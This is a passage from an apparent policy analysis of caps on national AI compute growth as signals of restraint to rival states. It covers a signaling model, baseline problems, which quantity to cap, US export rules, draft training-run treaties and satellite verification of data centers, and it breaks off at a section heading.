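At first sight, a growth cap fits Quek's installment costs well. The state gives up nothing on the day of the announcement, but each quarter its companies go without chips they would otherwise have installed. In the earlier example, where a cap of 50% annual growth replaced annual tripling, the country has 15 million fewer H100-equivalents at the end of the first year and 67.5 million fewer at the end of the second.

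A cap on compute growth is an imperfect example of a signal paid for in installments, because a government can stop paying. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender cannot escape, such as the upkeep of a structure that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain, from installments that it might later refuse to pay. Observers discount the second kind, and the sender may need to tie its hands to make them believable. A cap that a president could lift with a signature is the second kind, so it would need support from a law, a treaty or a penalty for quitting.

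Public commitments that tie a leader's hands may add little credibility here. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to an adversary, and cites experiments in which voters punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a survey experiment with the opposite result, but they still doubt that public disapproval would restrain a state about to gain overwhelming power.

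A cap also has a strength that Quek's pure installment lacks, because it leaves a country with fewer chips on the day it decides to race, whereas money spent on maintaining a base is just gone. If the country in the example abandoned its cap after two years and went back to tripling, it would need another 15 months to reach the 90 million H100-equivalents it could already have had. Past installments thus remain a handicap after the promise ends, and they hurt a state that wants to race more than one that doesn't.

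Giving up chips over time has another advantage. Patell and Guest warn of a "type shift" problem, in which a state's aims can change when its leaders change or when dominance comes within reach. A one-time sacrifice in 2027 would be poor evidence of the government's aims in 2030, but a government still holding its industry to the cap in 2030 is giving up chips at that time, which is evidence of its current aims.

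### When would only a peaceful state adopt a cap?

A simple model with purely illustrative numbers shows when a cap would separate peaceful states from aggressive ones. In the model, a cap costs any state *V* in lost commerce. A state that seeks dominance loses a further *S*, because the cap also slows its bid. Reassuring the rival is worth *R*, the harm the rival would otherwise do out of fear, such as cutting off vital materials, matching the build-up or attacking first. Yoder notes that states have a reason to reassure a rival only if it can hurt them. If it couldn't, *R* would be zero and no state would cap its compute to reassure it.

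A peaceful state adopts the cap if *R* is greater than *V*. A dominance-seeker adopts it if *R* is greater than *V + S*. The cap therefore separates them only when

V < R < V + S

This condition has the same form as Spence's condition on schooling. With *V* = 4 and *S* = 6, the cap works as a signal when *R* lies between 4 and 10. If *V* rises to 12, it works only when *R* lies between 12 and 18.

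| V | S | R | Peaceful state's gain from a cap | Dominance-seeker's gain from a cap | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | +3 | −3 | Only the peaceful state |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | +8 | +2 | Both |
| 12 | 6 | 7 | −5 | −11 | Neither |
| 12 | 6 | 14 | +2 | −4 | Only the peaceful state |

A rise in *V* moves the range upwards without narrowing it. If *R* stays at 7 while the AI industry grows and *V* rises from 4 to 12, the peaceful state stops using the signal, and a rival can no longer tell it from a dominance-seeker. Yoder considers this a general problem with reassurance. A resolute state can often make a threat without giving anything up, because it intends to carry the threat out, but most gestures of restraint require a sacrifice even from a state with no hostile aims. A higher *V* does help when *R* is so large that dominance-seekers would otherwise imitate the gesture, as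 in the second row. At *R* = 14, a rival can tell the two states apart if the cap costs 12 in commerce, but not if it costs 4.

The model assumes that both kinds of state value reassurance equally, but Patell and Guest deny this. A state planning to dominate gains more from avoiding a preventive war, because it also keeps its chance at dominance. Suppose reassurance is worth *R + E* to that state and *R* to the other. The cap then distinguishes the two only if *R* lies between *V* and *V + S − E*. With V = 4 and S = 6, an *E* of 2 narrows the range to between 4 and 8, and an *E* of 6 eliminates it. Patell and Guest conclude that an aggressive state would always be willing to bear sunk costs and installments, wait until it was strong enough, and then strike.

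Their conclusion depends on sacrifices that don't slow the aggressor's progress toward dominance. They define restraint as declining to exploit a decisive strategic advantage, and they set aside proposals to avoid gaining one. A growth cap belongs with those proposals, because it slows the aggressor's progress as well as imposing a burden on it. The disagreement then depends on whether *S* is larger than *E*. *S* would be large if progress depended mainly on new chips. It would be small if better algorithms or chips taken from other uses could replace new chips, or if the aggressor expected to drop the cap after a few months.

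A state that is only feigning restraint can also gain by waiting until it is stronger. Yoder argues that a state whose relative power is growing has a strong incentive to cooperate while it is weak, and he cites American uncertainty about China's intentions in the early 2000s. The United States is the rising state in AI compute, since its share of the world total has been growing. Chinese analysts could view American restraint as Americans once viewed China's, and conclude that good behavior today predicts little about behavior after a breakthrough.

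A cap could even signal the opposite of restraint. In the model, both states have the same *V*, but a government seeking dominance through one protected program might not care much about lost sales of chatbots and cloud services. Suppose its *V* is 4, while a peaceful state with a large commercial industry has a *V* of 12. The dominance-seeker then loses 4 + 6 = 10 by adopting the cap, and the peaceful state loses 12. If *R* is 11, only the dominance-seeker adopts the cap, and the rival should take it as a warning. A cap that exempted military and intelligence programs would be especially suspect, because the exemption would lower *S* while ordinary companies still bore *V*.

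### How far should the rival change its mind?

A cap would be an imperfect signal of restraint, because some peaceful states would refuse one under pressure from domestic lobbies and some states seeking dominance would accept one as a disguise. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists costly signaling as one reason for a rational audience to listen to someone trying to influence it, since some messages are easier to send when they are true. Bayes' rule determines how much accepting a cap should change a rival's beliefs.

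Suppose the rival starts with a 50% belief that the state seeks dominance, and expects 60% of peaceful states and 20% of dominance-seekers to adopt a cap. After seeing a cap, it should put the probability of a dominance-seeker at

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The rival's belief in hostile aims falls from 50% to 25%. The two adoption rates affect this result only through their ratio. If caps were ten times rarer, with 6% of peaceful states and 2% of dominance-seekers adopting them, the answer would still be 25%. The result also depends heavily on the starting belief. A rival that began 80% sure of hostile aims would still be 57% sure after seeing the cap.

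The same figures apply when a state refuses to adopt a cap. If 60% of peaceful states would adopt one, a refusal raises a rival's suspicion that the state has hostile aims from 50% to 67%. If only 6% would, suspicion rises to 51%. No state has yet offered a cap, which by this reasoning is weak evidence of hostile aims.

All of this assumes that the cap slows growth. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a shortage would have held growth below the cap anyway, and that every state, peaceful or not, would announce a cap in that case. It then expects 80% of peaceful states and 60% of dominance-seekers to announce a cap, so when it sees one, its suspicion that the state seeks dominance falls only from 50% to 43%. Doubt about whether the cap slows growth has removed more than two-thirds of its effect on the rival's suspicion.

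### Slowdowns that happened for other reasons

The baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe how much compute a country would have built without the cap. Patell and Guest note a similar problem in their own proposals. Spending on research to make AI models follow their rules may reveal little about restraint, since developers have good reasons to spend that money anyway. Compute growth has already slowed, or seemed to slow, several times for reasons unrelated to reassuring a rival.

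The current chip shortage is the clearest case of a slowdown that would not convince a rival of restraint. CNAS reports that the chipmaker TSMC has run the production lines behind the newest AI chips at or above full capacity since late 2025. Customers have booked its next generation of production through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory, the other main component, may stay scarce until 2030, according to the head of the supplier SK Hynix. Industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. If the US government had promised in early 2026 that the country's compute would no more than quadruple that year, the promise would have sounded like a limit but would not have changed how much compute the country added.

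The cause of slow growth also changes quickly. According to CNAS, power for data centers was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, before chips took its place. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). An observer would therefore have to know which input was scarce in a given year to judge whether a cap was slowing growth. A cap on electricity might have slowed growth in 2025 and had almost no effect a year later.

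Companies also slow down by choice. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-center capacity. In April, Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. The same month, Wells Fargo analysts reported that Amazon had paused some lease talks, mainly outside the United States, which Amazon described as routine capacity management. A foreign government that took these pauses as the start of a slowdown would have been wrong. CNAS puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion.

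In China, the state itself moved to slow data center construction. Local governments had rushed to build after Beijing launched a program in 2022 to move computing inland. According to *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026), a note for the consultancy Rosa & Roubini, operators typically used only 20–30% of the capacity, and many projects collapsed. China's planning agency responded by reviewing the whole sector. It now requires new projects to meet minimum rates of use and to sign up buyers for their computing power in advance, and it has barred local governments from smaller projects.

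These national rules resemble a growth cap, but their purpose is to stop waste. Beijing also wants to pool the idle machines in a national cloud that would work across regions by 2028. If pooling raised average use from 25% to 50%, the amount of compute in use would double without any new chips. An American official who counted construction permits would see restraint while China's usable compute was growing.

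China's limits on buying American chips are a harder case because they are plainly costly. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by CSET (2025). Balavadze writes that Chinese customs later reportedly stopped shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington had approved the sales. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders. It was unclear whether the stoppage was a formal ban, a temporary measure or a bargaining tactic.

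Chinese companies gave up compute that they wanted and could have bought, so the baseline problem does not arise. But the action fails as a signal of restraint, because its apparent aim was to build up domestic chipmakers and end China's dependence on the United States, which a state hoping to win a long contest would want. In the model, *V* is high but *S* is negative, because the sacrifice helps a dominance-seeker.

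Yoder calls this kind of problem "issue ambiguity". The observer sees what a state does but not which of its goals explains it, and a state trying to reassure has an incentive to give the most flattering explanation. A government whose grid was failing could announce a growth cap "for international stability", and a rival could not easily prove that the grid was the real reason.

### Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

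Climate diplomacy offers a precedent for limits that required no effort. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, in most cases relative to their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine accepted limits equal to their 1990 levels after their heavy industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union. From 2008 to 2012, Russia emitted about a third less than in 1990 and Ukraine emitted less than half its 1990 level, though neither country had much climate policy.

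The treaty allowed countries to sell the allowances they did not need. Critics called these surplus allowances "hot air", because a buyer could use them to emit more while the seller made no matching cut. By the end of 2012, unused allowances across all countries totalled roughly 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Russia had kept its promise in full, but nobody could tell from this how much it cared about the climate.

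A badly written growth cap could create a similar surplus, the compute equivalent of hot air. Suppose a chip shortage holds the country in the earlier example to 12 million H100-equivalents in the first year. If the cap sets a fixed path of 15 million and then 22.5 million, the country can use its unspent allowance when the shortage ends and grow by 88% in the second year without violating the cap. If the cap instead allows 50% growth from the country's actual stock, the second-year limit is 18 million, which removes the surplus of 4.5 million.

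The Kyoto countries tried to fix the flaw. For the period after 2012, they adopted a rule cancelling any part of a country's new allowance that exceeded its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. The European Union, Japan and several others also declared that they would not buy allowances carried over from the first period.

### Setting a baseline that a rival could trust

A government could copy the Kyoto repair and measure its cap against recent growth, for example by promising to limit growth to half the average rate of the past three years. Both sides could calculate the limit from past figures without trusting a forecast. But recent growth can be a poor guide to the next year. Chip sales grew much faster in 2023 than they have since, so an average that included 2023 would make the limit much looser. A government that expected negotiations could also raise the average by encouraging its companies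 to buy chips early.

A rival could judge a cap against planned growth instead of past growth, because data-center operators reserve chips, factory capacity and electricity years ahead. If a state set its cap below what its companies had already ordered, the rival could watch them cancel orders, and the loss would be immediate. But companies order more than they need when supplies are short. CNAS notes that during the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders for chips, which left manufacturers with excess capacity when the demand turned out to be inflated. TSMC's chief executive has said he worries about whether today's AI orders are real. A state could therefore give up orders its companies never needed and present that as a sacrifice.

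Permit prices would be a more direct test. The government could issue permits for new AI chips up to the level of the cap and let companies trade them. If a shortage was holding growth below the cap, there would be permits to spare and their price would be close to zero. If the cap was the real limit, companies would bid the price up, and a rival could see from the price how much the promise cost. In Europe's carbon market, the price of a permit fell from nearly €30 a tonne in 2008 to under €5 in 2013, after a recession left companies with more permits than they needed. But the government would run the market, and to impress a rival it could have a state-owned company buy permits to prop up the price. Even without manipulation, the price would measure only *V*, and the rival also needs to know about *S*.

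Another approach would tie the cap to world supply. If the United States promised to take no more than 60% of the world's new compute each year, down from about 78% in early 2026, it would give up compute whether chips were scarce or plentiful. But the promise would limit only the American lead, because American compute could still grow as fast as chip factories allowed. American companies might also install the remaining chips in friendly countries and use them remotely, and uncertainty about smuggled chips would leave both sides arguing about the total.

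The last option is for the state to buy the chips above its limit and leave them unpowered in a country over which it has little control. A rival would need no baseline, because it could count the forgone chips instead of guessing what the state might otherwise have built. This adapts a proposal by Patell and Guest that the United States could place AI chips in such a country, which could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its commitments. In their version, American companies would keep using the chips remotely. The unpowered chips would also be what Quek calls a reducible cost, because the state could recover them by keeping its promise. In his experiment, reducible costs were the only mechanism that raised credibility even when the cost was low.

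Depositing chips with a host and leaving them idle would be an expensive signal during a global chip shortage. The owner could also use them for a breakout as soon as the host returned them or the owner took them back by force. Patell and Guest see no easy way to decide how large the deposit should be, since one large enough to deter a state close to dominance is probably larger than any legislature would approve.

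## What exactly would be capped, and in what units?

The examples so far have counted a country's compute in H100-equivalents. A government might prefer to limit something it already records or controls, such as chip imports, electricity, building permits or investment, but the same percentage limit would then allow a quite different rate of compute growth. A promise to limit growth in data-center power to 25% a year would allow compute to grow by up to 75% a year. A promise to limit growth in chip spending to 25% a year could allow compute to more than double in the first year.

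### Chips installed

Installed compute is the closest of these quantities to what a rival fears, because it determines how fast the country could race tomorrow. A count of chips would miss much of its growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that the combined compute of the chips shipped doubled.

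H100-equivalents solve that problem, but they measure arithmetic and ignore how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, which often limits how fast it can run a finished model. This is why the world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than its stock of H100-equivalents. If the difference in growth rates persisted, a country that obeyed a 50% growth cap could still expand its capacity to run agents about 2.7-fold a year.

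A growth cap could set one limit on processing performance and another on memory speed, as a US export rule already does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review of sales to China only for chips below both of its limits.

It also matters whether the cap covers all the chips a company owns or only those it has switched on. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, perhaps 4 to 8 million were not yet running. If only running chips counted, companies could stockpile chips and plug them in on the day of a breakout. Neither count would include smuggled chips.

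### Chips made or imported

A government could instead limit the chips its country makes or imports each year. Customs offices and a small number of factories already keep records of these chips. But the limit would apply only to new chips, and yearly additions are now so large that slowing their growth would at first do little to slow the growth of the country's total stock.

Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of which arrived in the past year, the same share as in the world's stock at the end of 2025. If its government caps growth in annual purchases at 25%, the country can still add 8.3 million the next year, increasing its stock by 83%. The stock can grow by another 57% the year after, and its growth rate approaches 25% only after many years.

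The January 2026 rule sets a quota on chip flows to China as a ratio. An exporter may ship China no more than half the amount of an approved chip that American customers have received, so China's ceiling rises whenever American companies buy more of that chip.

### Megawatts connected or allotted

A limit on electricity covers every AI chip in the country, whoever made it and however it arrived. It is also a limit that a government with a state-run grid could impose directly. Its main leak is efficiency, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. If power grows by 25% a year and each watt delivers 40% more computation, compute grows by 75%:

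1.25 × 1.40 = 1.75

The 40% comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of the best chips had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still puts the improvement at roughly 40%. Companies' installed hardware improves a little more slowly than the best new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold each year, which implies that compute per watt rose about 33% a year. At this rate, compute would grow by 67% (1.25 × 1.33 ≈ 1.67).

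Both results assume that companies replace all their chips every year. If they kept every old chip and used only the extra 25% of power for new ones, compute would grow by 35% in the first year (0.25 × 1.4) and 45% in the second, and the rate would keep climbing towards 75%. A power cap would give companies a reason to replace chips sooner, since unplugging an old chip would be the cheapest way to get electricity for a better one. To hold compute growth to 50% a year when all chips are replaced annually, a government could let power grow by only 7% a year.

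The amount of compute per megawatt also varies from place to place. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. That is about 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Two countries with equal power limits could therefore have very different amounts of compute. And if the limit covered only grid connections, operators could avoid it by generating electricity on site.

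### Building permits

A permit shows what a developer intends to build. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes how its researchers combine permits with satellite images to estimate the compute, power and construction schedule of large sites. Developers usually get a permit well before they install the chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years, so a government that stopped issuing permits today would barely affect the compute installed next year.

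The number of permits would also be a poor measure of the build-out, because sites differ enormously in size. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data center, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Limiting permitted megawatts would be better, but as with any power cap, compute could still grow as chips became more efficient. Companies could also refill a finished building with stronger chips, convert an ordinary data center, or save approvals obtained before the cap began for later use. Permits are more useful as an early warning than as the quantity to limit.

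### Capital spending

Spending is the easiest of the five to find in company accounts but the least closely tied to AI capability. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* found that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. Spending that grew by 25% a year would therefore buy about 86% more compute each year than the year before. Even if spending stopped growing, the country in the import example would double its compute in the first year, because it would spend as much as it did in the year its compute tripled and get better chips for the money.

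Compute per dollar also grows unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A government that set a spending limit during the flat period would have promised much more restraint than it delivered. Companies could also get more compute under the limit by switching from Nvidia, whose prices include a high margin, to chips designed in-house, or by renting, which moves the cost out of capital spending.

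The table compares 25% limits on the four quantities that convert into compute. Every row starts with the same country and assumes that computation per watt rises 40% a year and computation per dollar rises 49% a year. Companies keep their old chips in every row except the fourth.

| Quantity limited to 25% growth a year | Growth of compute in the first year | Growth of compute in the long run |
|---|---|---|
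| Installed compute | 25% | 25% |
| Compute of chips made or imported | 83% | 25% |
| Power, with old chips kept | 35% | 75% |
| Power, with all chips replaced every year | 75% | 75% |
| Spending on chips | 124% | 86% |

Installed or owned compute is the best quantity for the promise to cap. A second limit on power would be useful because hidden chips also need electricity, though the government would have to tighten that limit each year as efficiency improved.

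### A real quota in numbers

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, shows what drafting a national compute quota involves. It set how much AI compute most countries could buy from suppliers subject to US export law. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, faced no national limit. By default, BIS would refuse sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nearly all other countries received an allowance.

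The rule's unit was *total processing performance*, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so a chip's TPP is similar across number formats.

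The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived by AGORA, gave each country an allowance of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. TrendForce, a market research company, reports a figure of 49,901 H100-equivalents from the think tank CSIS. Colossus 2 alone has about 30 times that much compute. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its allowance doubled.

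An exporter imposed this limit on its customers, and it did not signal restraint by either side. India could not show peaceful intentions by staying under a cap that the United States had set. The United States was not restraining itself either. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, gave the aim as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". American companies with the rule's most flexible authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

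The quota was also never tested in practice. Exporters had 120 days before they needed to comply, and in May 2025, as that period ended, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The rule's text is still useful because its drafters had to settle most of the questions a growth cap would raise.

### Writing the number

The first choice is whether to cap growth as a percentage or as a fixed yearly addition. The 50% cap in the earlier example would let the country grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 33.8 million in three years. If it could instead add 5 million a year, it would reach only 25 million, and its annual growth rate would fall from 50% in the first year to 25% in the third without further negotiation. The two kinds of cap would also have different effects on the gap between a leader and a follower, which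 would matter if a rival were asked to match the cap.

The Diffusion Rule raised its limit by fixed amounts for foreign companies that passed its security checks. Each could have 633 million TPP in a country in the first quarter of 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and another 316.5 million each quarter until early 2026. The additions then rose to 791 million a quarter, until the limit reached 5.06 billion, about 320,000 H100s, where it stayed for all of 2027. The limit grew by 50% in the first quarterly increase, 20% in the fourth, and 42% in the fifth, when the larger additions began. A rival would need to calculate these growth rates from the schedule to see when the promise restricted growth most.

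The *start date* decides which chips do not count against the cap. BIS counted licensed chips from 1 January 2025, twelve days before it announced the rule, so orders rushed in after the announcement would still use up the allowance. It ignored everything that countries had bought earlier. A percentage cap has to include the existing stock, because the cap is calculated from it. At the world totals given above, a 50% cap would permit 30 million H100-equivalents a year later if the baseline were all chips sold by the end of 2025, but 18 to 24 million if it were only running chips. A country that overstated its initial stock would therefore have a looser cap in every later year.

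Drafters also have to decide how to count chips that wear out. Under the Diffusion Rule's company allowances, chips that broke, disappeared, moved elsewhere or went to another buyer no longer counted. A similar rule in a growth cap would let a country replace retired compute in addition to its permitted growth. If a country may grow from 10 million to 15 million units of compute and retires 1 million, it can buy 6 million. The credit has to be based on the compute of the retired chips rather than their number, because one new chip can provide as much compute as several old ones. It should also require proof of destruction, because a "retired" chip that sits in a warehouse or is sold to a subsidiary abroad could still be used in a breakout.

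Letting companies carry over unused allowance makes a cap more flexible but less credible. The company schedule in the Diffusion Rule was cumulative, so a company that installed nothing in one quarter could catch up in the next. The Kyoto surplus showed that this is risky when a shortage, rather than the cap, is limiting growth. Letting companies carry over unused allowance for only one quarter would allow for late deliveries without letting a country save up two years of growth and use it at once.

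Exemptions can undo a cap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents didn't count toward a country's three-year allowance of 50,000. The exemption applied to each buyer each year, with subsidiaries counted under their parent company, so 30 separate buyers could have doubled a country's allowance in one year. The quota also left out weaker chips. It covered those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's analysis. Approved companies had their own allowances, which did not count against the host country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

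A commercial AI industry would be most tempted by an exemption for chips that serve customers. Suppose 45% of the 10 million chips do so, the share in Gan's model. If the cap lets these triple while the rest grow by 50%, the country would have 21.8 million chips after a year instead of 15 million. It could then get 2.6 times as much compute for research by cutting off its customers. An exemption would be safer if hardware in the chips could verify that they were only running finished models, but engineers have not yet built a tamper-resistant way of doing this that rivals would trust.

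A review clause lets the parties correct a badly set cap. BIS planned to review its country allowances every year and gave no figures beyond 2027, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the industry. That suits a regulator, which can change its own rule, but in a promise to a rival an open-ended review looks like a way out. The agreement should state which limit applies if the reviewers disagree and how to count future chips. Leaving the last agreed rate in force would make it harder to end the cap by stalling the talks.

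### Whose compute counts?

A data center in Malaysia might hold chips that belong to a Singaporean company and serve an AI developer in Beijing. Its compute would count as Malaysia's if measured by location, Singapore's by owner, and China's by user. Epoch AI tracks owners and users separately because the two differ so much. A cap that covered only chips on a country's own soil would let its companies exceed the limit by building or renting compute abroad.

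Such arrangements are common. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The United States restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is the compute of about 760 H100s. The rule also covers data centers that start serving such customers after receiving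 the chips. Those that already served them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require licences, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

Like the Diffusion Rule, this is a restriction on others. According to BIS (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centers in third countries. But a state that wanted to count its own companies' overseas compute could use the same definition, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The Diffusion Rule used this test alongside the location of the chips. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* points out that the test made Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, count as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

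The threshold can easily miss rented compute. A customer that rented 700 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites would have 70,000 without exceeding the limit at any of them. BIS partly dealt with this by treating data centers that share work over a network as one. A national cap would also have to add up each company's rentals across all sites. It would need a rule about time too, because a company that rents 10,000 chips for one month uses about as much computation as one that rents 833 for a year. An annual average would hide the short burst that a rival fears, so the cap should count the peak number of chips rented.

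For a cap meant to reassure a rival, the safest total includes both the compute inside the country, which its government could seize, and the compute its companies own or rent elsewhere. Some chips would then count toward two countries' totals, which would be a problem for a treaty dividing up the world's supply but does little harm when the aim is to limit what any one state could use in a race.

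### Treaties that limit training runs

The two draft treaties that come closest to a growth cap regulate how companies use compute but don't limit its growth. The 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, regulate those above 10^21, and require a conference at least once a year to revise the ban's threshold. Governments would have to report large concentrations of advanced chips but could build as many chips as they liked. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 10 million of them could perform 10^24 in less than two minutes.

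The second draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes the same ban at 10^24 operations and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover models far weaker than today's best. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 hidden chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and at first station inspectors beside the hardware to check its use.

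Limiting use this closely makes a limit on growth seem less necessary. According to notes on a related treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, chip production would continue because the chips are valuable for permitted services and monitoring should contain the danger. Chip purchases within the treaty would normally get approval, but purchases of chipmaking machines would not, because a chip lasts only a few years, while a country that built a factory and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer.

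The weak point is that the response window shrinks in Gan's model, because a state that expelled the inspectors would keep every chip added under the treaty. A growth cap could make the window shrink more slowly. If inspectors cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling, the harsher fallback in the notes is to ban the production of new AI chips. The world's compute would then shrink as old chips failed.

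## Could a rival see whether the cap was being kept?

A limit on installed compute reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. A state can make some checks without permission through *national technical means*, its own tools for watching another state, such as satellites. Other checks need the watched state to take part, for example by admitting inspectors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state watching alone can learn little about what another country's computers are calculating, but can still make out "the broad shape" of the country's activities, including its investment in compute and power. Checking a growth cap depends mainly on that broad shape, because the rival needs to know only roughly how fast the country's stock of chips is growing, not which models it is training.

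### Watching data centers go up

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is the best public measure of what outsiders can learn without help. The database covers 99 sites whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Its *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI compiles the database from commercial satellite images, local permits and company statements, so a government with its own reconnaissance satellites and spies should be able to find more.

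AI data centers are conspicuous because they need so much cooling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one rack of Nvidia's recent chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. To remove the heat, operators install large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Researchers also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which help tell a data center from a warehouse.

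The researchers then estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. They fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which uses a unit's type, size and fans to predict how much heat it can remove. They multiply this by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity. Part of that capacity removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so they divide by a correction factor to get the power of the computing equipment alone. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating from the water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

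Most estimates are less precise. When the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects its power estimate for a single site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

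These methods also work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. Two more had opened by August 2026, bringing the total to about 81,000. The researchers dated the openings partly from the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. They also saw the shell of another building, which they expect to open in early 2028.

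Satellite images can show when companies' announcements are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first said the site would open in the third quarter of 2025, then later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. A rival that relied on press releases would have overestimated growth in 2025.

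In Memphis, outside observers caught a company exceeding a numerical limit. Permits for xAI's Colossus data center covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and an image from October 2025 shows 12. The photographs came from a specially hired aircraft, and a foreign government could not fly one over Memphis without permission. The analyst thinks satellite images would have been enough to count the turbines.

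Images are more useful for tracking construction than operation, because the outside of a finished site changes little. They are also better for following a known site than for finding a new one, so researchers depend on news, permits and disclosures to know where to look. This favors Chinese observers of the United States over American observers of China, because American permit files often include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds, and they left China out of their chart of planned growth to 2030 because they had too little information.

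### From megawatts to chips

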